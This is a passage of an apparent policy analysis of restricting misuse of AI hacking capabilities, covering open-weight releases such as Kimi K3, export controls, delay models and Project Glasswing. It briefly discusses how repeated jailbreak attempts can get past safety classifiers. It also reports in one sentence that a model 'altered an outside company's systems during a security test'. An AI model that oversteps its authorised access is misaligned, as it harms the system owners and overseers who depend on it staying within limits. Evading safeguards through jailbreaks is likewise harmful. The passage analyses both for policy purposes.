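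A provider can ban an account only after noticing the misuse, and the user may come back under another name. Stricter detection catches more of these people but also bans more innocent users. A provider with 100 million users that wrongly banned one in 10,000 would shut out 10,000 people. Bans still make misuse slower and more expensive, especially when opening a new account requires another identity check.

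Safeguards have a similar trade-off. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them is less likely to reach anything dangerous. Blocking more of these requests is safer but makes the model less useful to people who fix software, because their requests often resemble an attacker's.

Even a very good filter can fail against someone who keeps trying. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. That figure is only an illustration, because Anthropic says the rare answers its new classifier misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it can close an account before the hundredth attempt. Together, filters, monitoring and bans can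 make a hosted model difficult to misuse, but they do not stop a banned user from switching to a downloadable model.

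## What can still be restricted once the weights are public?

Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model, but governments can regulate the businesses that most users depend on. These include websites that host the file, cloud providers that rent out chips, and companies that run the model for customers. Regulation affects people who need these businesses, but an attacker with a stored copy and a couple of servers can do without them.

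The main test in 2026 was Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Before then, the White House accused the company of distilling an American model. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that illegally copy American AI or add them to the Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply a company on that list, and the government usually refuses it. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway.

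### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it the world's largest open-weight model at the time, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. The files total 1.56 terabytes, or about half a byte per weight, because Moonshot stores most of the weights in a compressed format. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

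One user ran the model on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each and posted the results on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. The weights filled about 103 of the 141 gigabytes on each chip. The model took 13 minutes to start, then wrote about 17 tokens a second for a single user, or 147 a second in total across 54 simultaneous requests. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, the two servers cost $48 an hour. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a small company or a criminal group could afford it.

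### What Washington and Beijing did next

By early December, the US government had imposed restrictions involving government computers and chips, but had not restricted ordinary downloads. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. In November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The government's voluntary programme for testing new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group for smaller technology companies.

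The Entity List was a less certain threat than it sounded. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, an interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but by June 2026 the administration was still holding back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but would not in itself stop an American from using Kimi K3.

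Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to go further. They began an inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Their report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations. The main restrictions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, would bar Chinese-developed models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

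Beijing, meanwhile, proposed to control which models leave China. On 16 October, two ministries published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP;
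- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models do meet the size test. But the draft would not apply to Kimi K3, because the Commerce Ministry says the controls exclude technology already released as open source, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

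The draft would also prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and would restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026). Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface, since the ministry does not count that as an export. Washington had taken the opposite view in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

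The new list was still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary rule has required companies to register exports since 16 October. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of what a company must register.

The United States also restricted the export of weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allies, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. It did not cover published weights. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Both governments thus wrote their controls for unpublished weights, the only kind an export licence can hold back.

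### Where a government can still apply pressure

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Domestic rules have the same limitation.

| Point of control | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
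| Download sites | Casual users, and companies that want an official copy | Anyone who already has a copy | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks |
| Cloud hosts | Users without enough chips of their own | Owners of a few servers | Foreign hosts, or renting chips without saying what for |
| Commercial licences | Large companies that sell access to the model | Internal users and small hosts | Ignoring the licence, or choosing a model with looser terms |
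| Government procurement | Public agencies and their contractors | Other companies, and attackers | Products built on a banned model under another name |
| Payments | Customers who pay the developer | Anyone who uses the free weights | Resellers and foreign intermediaries |
| Chips | Companies that train models or serve many users | Small users, and owners of chips already sold | Front companies, or chips from other suppliers |

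Hugging Face is an American company, so it would have to obey an American order to delete Kimi K3. The order would make the model harder to find, but would not affect copies people have downloaded since 27 July.

A cloud provider is easy to regulate if it sells access to Kimi K3 as a service, because it chose the model and can stop offering it. But many providers also rent out bare chips, and they may not know which model a customer has loaded on them. To find out, they would have to inspect the customer's files or activity, which would be a serious intrusion for businesses that handle confidential data.

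Restrictions would be easy to apply to companies that use models through service providers. Airbnb said that it ran a limited number of Chinese models, only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. A rule for those providers would cover all of that use. Companies that run models on their own servers are harder to find. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that 60 per cent of American traffic on the service in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to the House report, such figures could "drastically understate" how common the models are, because private use does not appear in OpenRouter's billing records.

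**Licences and payments.** Moonshot AI made some users of Kimi K3 easier to regulate by trying to earn money from them. Its licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement if the company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in a year. Internal use is free, and a company can build the model into a product's features without such an agreement, though the largest products must display the name "Kimi K3".

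Webster and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that this matters for sanctions. Hosts could previously download a Moonshot model and sell access without contacting the company. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit such use, since a download could count as an exempt transfer of "information". A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction. The Commerce Department could block it under its power over technology deals with foreign adversaries, or the government could make it illegal by sanctioning Moonshot.

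Sanctions would also stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its own hosted service, which would reduce the company's revenue, and would probably push large American hosts to drop the model. But customers could switch to a host abroad or to a different model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence lets anyone sell access without the developer's agreement. These measures could succeed if the government's aim is to punish Moonshot, but they would do much less to keep a capability from people who never intended to pay for it.

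**Government procurement.** A government can restrict what it buys without banning it for everyone else. Analysts at two Washington think tanks suggested that procurement rules and published findings about security risks would be more workable than a general ban. Procurement rules could keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems, which is useful if the models contain hidden flaws, but they would not stop anyone from using the models to attack those systems.

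The rules would also need to cover models built on other models. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a contractor using Composer 2 could be using Chinese technology without realising it. National Law Review reports that roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. An agency would have to ask suppliers which models theirs were built on, and might have no easy way to check the answer.

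The Record reports that the chairmen also expect removing Chinese models to take years if the government waits. A company that buys access to a model can often switch suppliers, but one that has trained its own product on top of a model may have to retrain and retest that product. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", so the threat of restrictions can influence a company before there is a ban.

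The November rule on advanced chips covers data centres anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing power. This limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, and chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts using them for such a customer.

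This could make it much harder to train a successor to Kimi K3. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 760 of them would take about two years to perform 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the amount used to train the largest Chinese models. But the two servers in the Hugging Face report have about 2 per cent of the computing power that the rule allows, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips abroad to run dozens of copies without reaching the limit. The rule also doesn't restrict users based in most other countries.

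A company could try to hide its ownership or spread its work across several providers. The rule addresses some of this by counting linked data centres together and requiring suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. The rule's legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. The department had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it doubted that it already had it.

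### Do weights count as speech?

In the US, requiring a licence to publish weights might also raise a constitutional problem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that an outright ban on freely available Chinese models could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

Nobody knows whether the courts would decide that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. One could argue that publishing them is a way to share research, because other developers study them and build on them. On the other hand, a file of 2.8 trillion numbers is of little use to a human reader, and most people download it to run the model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

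If Congress creates a licensing system for releasing model weights, it seems sensible to include clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt judicial review, which American courts have generally required of licensing systems for speech. These safeguards would give developers a fairer process even if the courts later decided that weights are not speech. Without them, the whole system might fail just when the government first needed to stop a dangerous release. Rules on chips or government purchases carry less of this risk because they do not stop anyone from publishing or downloading a model.

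### Would a ban make people safer?

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models, but wants to ban any model that fails a mandatory safety assessment. He argues that criminals would still need a site such as Hugging Face or a cloud provider such as Amazon, and an American ban could apply to both. In his view, outlawed models would move underground and become unattractive, if not unavailable, to ordinary users. He compares such a ban to those on guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments consider worthwhile even though some people break them.

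MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary users. Most companies would not risk prosecution to save money on AI, and many individuals would not search for an illegal copy. But he overstates how much criminals depend on American companies, since they can run a foreign or stored copy on their own chips. He acknowledges that users and facilities outside American jurisdiction are a problem, and wants the United States to address it by cooperating with China.

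Dario Amodei argues that an American ban on Chinese models would not fix anything. According to The Decoder, he wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" and that a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. His own company would benefit from that protection, which makes his opposition more credible. He wants stricter controls on chips and mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed.

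The technology industry made its case against prohibition in a letter that appeared three days before Moonshot published its weights. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that 32 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that dependence on a few closed models creates its own risks. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) quotes their warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

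Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open-weight models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the people who run them, and Microsoft rents out computing power. The signatories' argument about defenders is still good, since a ban would take a model away from law-abiding security teams but not from criminals. It is weaker for biology, where defenders may need years to use what they learn. The signatories' concession about lost control is also a good reason to test a model before releasing its weights, as both Amodei and MacCarthy want.

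The House chairmen mainly fear that American companies will come to depend on China, and that Chinese models may gain abilities that ordinary security tests miss. Uren finds the report vague on the security risks, and thinks the greater danger is that American developers cannot compete with cheap Chinese models. Using an American model through its developer's service can cost up to 30 times as much per token as using a Chinese one.

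The chairmen also recommend a national programme to support American open-weight models, including public computing power. This could reduce dependence on China, but it would not leave attackers with fewer capable models. If the programme produced a model as good at hacking as the best Chinese ones, attackers could download that too. A government that wants to limit misuse would have to apply the same safety tests to American models.

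### If developers stop publishing their best weights

The supply of new open-weight models may shrink even without an American ban. The Center for a New American Security's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* raised this possibility in October and considers what it would mean for countries that want to control their own AI. Moonshot's new licence shows that at least one developer wants more revenue from its models, and Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. Alibaba also plans models with between five and ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). All would be large enough to need a licence under the Chinese draft.

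For now, the draft would make licences for open-source releases automatic. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, but is not doing so. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to keep publishing. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, and the company became well known abroad only after it began to release weights. ChinaTalk sees an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final, which would increase the supply in the short term.

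If Chinese developers did stop releasing weights, the decision would affect only later models. Kimi K3 would remain on thousands of drives, under a licence that permits people to copy and modify it. The benefit would grow gradually. If open-weight models were six months behind closed models in hacking when releases stopped, they would be about 18 months behind a year later, or less if people had improved Kimi K3 in the meantime.

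Developers in other countries could also fill the gap. Meta, for instance, planned in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of a model that had altered an outside company's systems during a security test.

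## Who is delayed by a restriction, and what is the delay worth?

Most restrictions on an existing capability only delay people until they get a copy or a comparable model by some other route. The value of the delay depends on who has to wait longest and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### How long does closing one route delay someone?

Commey's model, which adds up the rates at which an actor's independent routes lead to a substitute, also shows how long a restriction delays that actor. Each rate is constant, so an actor who has searched for two years without success is no closer to finding a substitute than one who started today. If the total rate is *λ* per year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance of having access by time *t* is 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

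Suppose a criminal group could buy access from a careless reseller (rate 0.5 a year), use a foreign open-weight model (0.3) or steal the weights (0.2). These invented rates add up to 1 a year, so the group waits a year on average. If the government shuts down the resellers, the total falls to 0.5 and the average wait doubles to two years.

| Time since the search began | Chance of access with all routes open (per cent) | Chance with the first route closed (per cent) |
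|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63 | 39 |
| 2 years | 86 | 63 |
| 3 years | 95 | 78 |
| 5 years | 99 | 92 |

An official could truthfully say that this measure doubled the average wait, but 78 per cent of such groups would still have the capability within three years. The delay also depends on which route the government closes. If it prevented theft but left the resellers alone, the average wait would rise only from 12 months to 15.

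### When do defenders wait longer than attackers?

Commey applies the model to three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to pursue substitutes. Casual attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers who maintain software with little money or legal advice.

A restriction gives skilled attackers an advantage over defenders if the attackers' total rate of obtaining the restricted capability is higher. In Commey's illustrative figures, skilled attackers have a rate of 0.95 per year and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. These are averages, so a defender may still obtain the capability first in a particular case.

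Commey compares the two groups over the long run by adding up the time each can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate *ρ*, the total is *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)). At his rate of 0.35, the total is about 2.09 years for the attackers and 1.90 for the defenders, so the restriction slightly favours the attackers here.

In the same model, a share e<sup>−*λ*</sup> of each group would still lack the capability after a year of restriction, and would gain it if the restriction were lifted. That is 39 per cent of the skilled attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders, so publishing the AI model would help a larger share of the defenders. Casual attackers have a rate near zero, because they would not train, distil or steal anything. Almost all of them would still lack the capability, so a restriction delays them most. That delay is the best argument for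 restricting an AI model that skilled attackers will soon match.

Commey does not conclude that publishing is generally better, because the result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, publication would give the capability to 82 per cent of the attackers and only 22 per cent of the defenders. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. If a hostile state already has a substitute, a restriction does not delay that state, so officials have to justify the restriction by the other people it delays.

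### What must a defender-first window achieve?

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders can use a model's capability before it becomes generally available. Early access protects people only if the defenders find their own weaknesses, repair them and install the repairs before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone.

Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders complete this work, *λ<sub>S</sub>* the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the length of the window in years. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

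*μ* / (*μ* + *λ<sub>S</sub>*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ<sub>S</sub>*)*τ*</sup>).

Commey gives an example in which defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Making it longer hardly helps, because even a window that never closed would succeed only about 11 per cent of the time.

His main illustrative figures are more favourable to defenders, who need about five months on average, while attackers need slightly more than a year. With these figures, a one-year window succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. A two-week window, like the one Z.ai gave its partners before it published GLM-5.3, would succeed about 9 per cent of the time. In two weeks, organisations can start looking for flaws, but most could not finish repairing them.

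### What if the routes are connected?

The model assumes that the developer keeps to its announced plan, that a substitute either is good enough or isn't, and that rates are constant and independent. Nobody has measured these rates for any real group of attackers or defenders, and Commey says public evidence does not settle them.

The least realistic assumption is that the routes are independent. Suppose the criminal group's three routes all depend on the same small team, so they speed up and slow down together. In the extreme case, the reseller route always succeeds first. The average wait is then two years instead of one, and closing either of the slower routes adds no delay. Adding up the rates would have made the group look faster than it was and given the government credit for closing routes that made no difference.

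Shared dependence can also help a government. If every route needs chips, restricting chips slows all of them at once.

Attackers and defenders can also gain access at the same time, when someone publishes a model. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview delayed attackers and defenders who wanted a model that could build browser exploits as well as that one, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Afterwards it delayed hardly anyone who could run GLM-5.3. A constant rate represents such an event badly, because it gives attackers some chance of finding a substitute in the first week, when there may be none, and leaves some of them waiting long after everyone can download one.

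Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, a defender-first window in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations he tested, not the probability that each policy is best. When he allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access rose to 32 per cent. The model helps identify what a policy's supporters must believe, but it can't determine which policy a government should choose.

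### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic has run the best-documented defender-first window so far. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because its new model was so good at computer security tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

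The partners made good use of the head start on their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks, another partner, estimated that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. These are the partners' own accounts, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its products.

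Open-source software was much harder to repair, because volunteers maintain a large part of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and judged about 91 per cent to be real. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

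Anthropic also keeps a public tally of everything it reports, whatever the severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for 22 May, and the later figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
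| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and knew of about three a day that maintainers fixed.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier responded to the May figures by complaining that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic answered that finders by convention keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days, and that it misses some patches because maintainers do not always announce them. This defence was reasonable in May, but by November the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported before early August, and the backlog was larger than ever.

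An unpatched flaw may do no harm, since an attacker still has to find it. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of privately held flaws each year, but that figure may no longer hold. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now want people to treat any bug found with AI as already public.

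A defender's work isn't finished until users have installed the patch, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without help. It did the same for eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows. GLM-5.3 can also build exploits from Firefox patches.

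The partners also covered only a small part of the world that needed protection. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Counting organisations understates Glasswing's reach, because one fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs it, but such a fix does little for a hospital that runs old software and has nobody to update it.

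In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later. By then, partners that could fix and distribute their own software had repaired many serious flaws, but most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed.

Anthropic has since turned the window into a permanent arrangement. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers that model only to organisations it has vetted. The public gets Fable 5.2, the more heavily safeguarded version. Vetted defenders therefore keep an advantage over people who use the public version for as long as its safeguards work, but not over someone with a comparable downloaded model.

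### What did the public records for 2026 show?

If AI had greatly changed the contest between attackers and defenders, one might expect to see it in public vulnerability records. In those records, Lbath and colleagues found large changes in how many flaws people disclosed, but not in how quickly anyone fixed or exploited them.

There were more than twice as many disclosures in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in July to October 2026. Where the age of the code is known, serious bugs at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often.

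Owners of code seem to have gained the most. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while records from third parties, such as independent researchers, rose 1.6-fold. This fits the experience of Glasswing's partners, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview caused the increase. Fewer than 3 per cent of the records name an AI system as the finder, and most name no tool.

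Fixes took about as long as before. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes reports of flaws to software makers. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was higher, at 148 days, but that quarter includes only 28 fixed cases. Google's Chrome team fixed bugs whose discovery was credited to AI systems in a median of 16 to 26 days.

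These medians count only flaws that somebody fixed. A programme's median could stay the same even if it received twice as many reports and fixed no more of them than before. The share of reports that maintainers fix is therefore as important as the median.

| Reports | Share fixed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, selected reports | 94 |
| Google's Project Zero, selected reports, 2019 to 2021 | 93 |
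| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 25 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 5 |

The programmes report different kinds of flaws, and some of Anthropic's reports are recent, so careful selection may explain only part of the difference. More people to check reports and write patches still seem likely to do more good than another thousand reports.

Attackers did not speed up noticeably either. The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities shows the same short delay as in earlier years. Public exploit code appeared a little later, a median of five days after disclosure, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. The pace of attacks was steady before and after Anthropic restricted the model, but we cannot tell from these records whether Glasswing prevented any attacks, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

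Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for access controls on models as weak because nobody has measured how the controls affect misuse. They conclude that restricting frontier models delays the spread of dangerous capabilities by only months, and they advise defenders to assume that attackers already have them.

### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

If the delay lasts only months, defenders need a plan for using it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when it is clear which dangerous capability is coming, and ends when that capability is widely available to bad actors.

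Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A government may want to control whatever models are the most advanced at a given time. These will probably keep needing enormous computing clusters, which are fairly easy to find. Or it may want to control a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. This gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls. A government would have to monitor ever smaller computers and ever more people to keep such a capability from everyone indefinitely.

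She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can keep a capability private for longer, which is why she supports limited restrictions. Researchers can also recognise the danger earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices. For browser exploits, the buffer lasted about four months if it began with the announcement of Mythos Preview. An accurate forecast a year before that announcement would have extended the buffer to about sixteen months without delaying any model.

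*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with the time a restriction gives them. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability, taking as given how far the capability has spread. Harm comes about in five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two steps and adaptation on the other three.

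Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. They apply this division to risks including attacks on critical infrastructure, and it also works for biology, with measures that Toner suggests.

| Kind of measure | An attack on a water company's computers | The release of an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the harmful use harder or riskier | Detect intrusions and prosecute attackers | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
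| Defence: reduce the first harm | Use AI to find and repair weaknesses | Stockpile protective equipment and detect outbreaks early |
| Remedy: limit the wider effects | Keep backup systems and plans for rapid repair | Prepare to produce vaccines and treatments quickly |

Defenders can take all of these measures without knowing which model an attacker used. Backup pumps, for example, help whether the intruder had Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 or no AI.

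For software, the measures with the best evidence are mostly old ones. Lbath and colleagues give their only "strong" grade to memory-safe programming languages, which prevent common mistakes in how programs handle memory. Such mistakes caused 76 per cent of vulnerabilities in Google's Android platform in 2019 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent automatic updates took 27 days to patch half of them, while manual updates took 41. Nobody has yet tested these measures specifically against attackers who use AI, but they reduce the number of flaws or the time any attacker has to exploit them.

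### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should rely mainly on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a breakthrough made capable models much cheaper to train, a country that had only tried to keep them scarce would have little protection.

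They also expect restrictions to become more severe as they fail. A government that begins by delaying a few releases may eventually also have to restrict open-weight models, hosted access and the publication of research. These restrictions would burden companies and users who had done nothing wrong. If a restriction delays access by only a few months, they write, the urgent priority should be preparing for its end.

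Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to software until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They became basic tools of defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do and have fuller access to them.

The comparison supports giving defenders good tools, but it is less reassuring about attackers. A fuzzer mostly finds inputs that crash a program, and turning a crash into a working attack has usually required an expert. GLM-5.3 can do some of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change will not be painless, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that restricting access may help in the short run. They call efforts like Project Glasswing "important but insufficient".

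They also explain why governments have spent so little on resilience. A president can restrict a few companies by order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and small agencies takes legislation, money and cooperation between many offices, which the US government has found difficult. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, because repairs won't make the country safer if the government can't organise them.

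### Can defences keep up in biology?

Dario Amodei's argument that biological defences take years is a serious challenge to this approach. In his July statement for Anthropic, he worries that attackers could use widely available materials. His example of such a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. He does not claim to know that attackers will have the advantage, and wants rigorous tests before release to find out.

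Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous supplies now. If an attack needs synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier, screening could stop it years before a vaccine was ready. If Amodei is right about widely available materials, screening would catch much less.

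Suppose that a biological defence takes three years on average and that skilled attackers need two years to find a substitute for a restricted model. Commey's formula then gives the defence a 40 per cent chance of being ready first, even if the developer never releases the model. Doubling the attackers' wait to four years would raise the chance to 57 per cent. Halving the time needed for the defence would have the same effect, because in this case only the ratio between the two times matters. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that in biology, pursuing either restriction or adaptation is not a good reason to neglect the other.

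### What if the buffers are shrinking?

Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking had shrunk to 4 to 7 months by July. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. The capability may also be cheap once open-weight models have it. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

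That is probably too little time for ordinary patching. The Zero Day Initiative's median fix takes more than three months. According to research cited by Lbath and colleagues, a patch for software on company computers can then take over six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines. Together, these take more than nine months, not counting the time the organisation needs to find the flaw. This total is rough because it adds a median to the time for a nearly complete rollout, and the rollout figure dates from 2019, but it is well above AISI's estimate.

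Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She says she doesn't like society's chances if several such dangers arrive within a few years. But a shorter buffer also means that restrictions gain less time, so it isn't a reason to rely on them instead. It strengthens the case for measures that work before anyone has found the particular flaw, such as separating critical systems from the rest of a network, installing updates automatically and replacing software that nobody maintains.

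## What did earlier attempts to withdraw a dangerous technology achieve?

Governments have tried to withdraw other dangerous technologies by destroying weapons, restricting software exports and closing criminal websites. South Africa's nuclear arsenal has stayed dismantled for 35 years. At the other extreme, every criminal service that police closed in one 2023 operation came back, half of them within two days.

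### Nuclear weapons and lost skills

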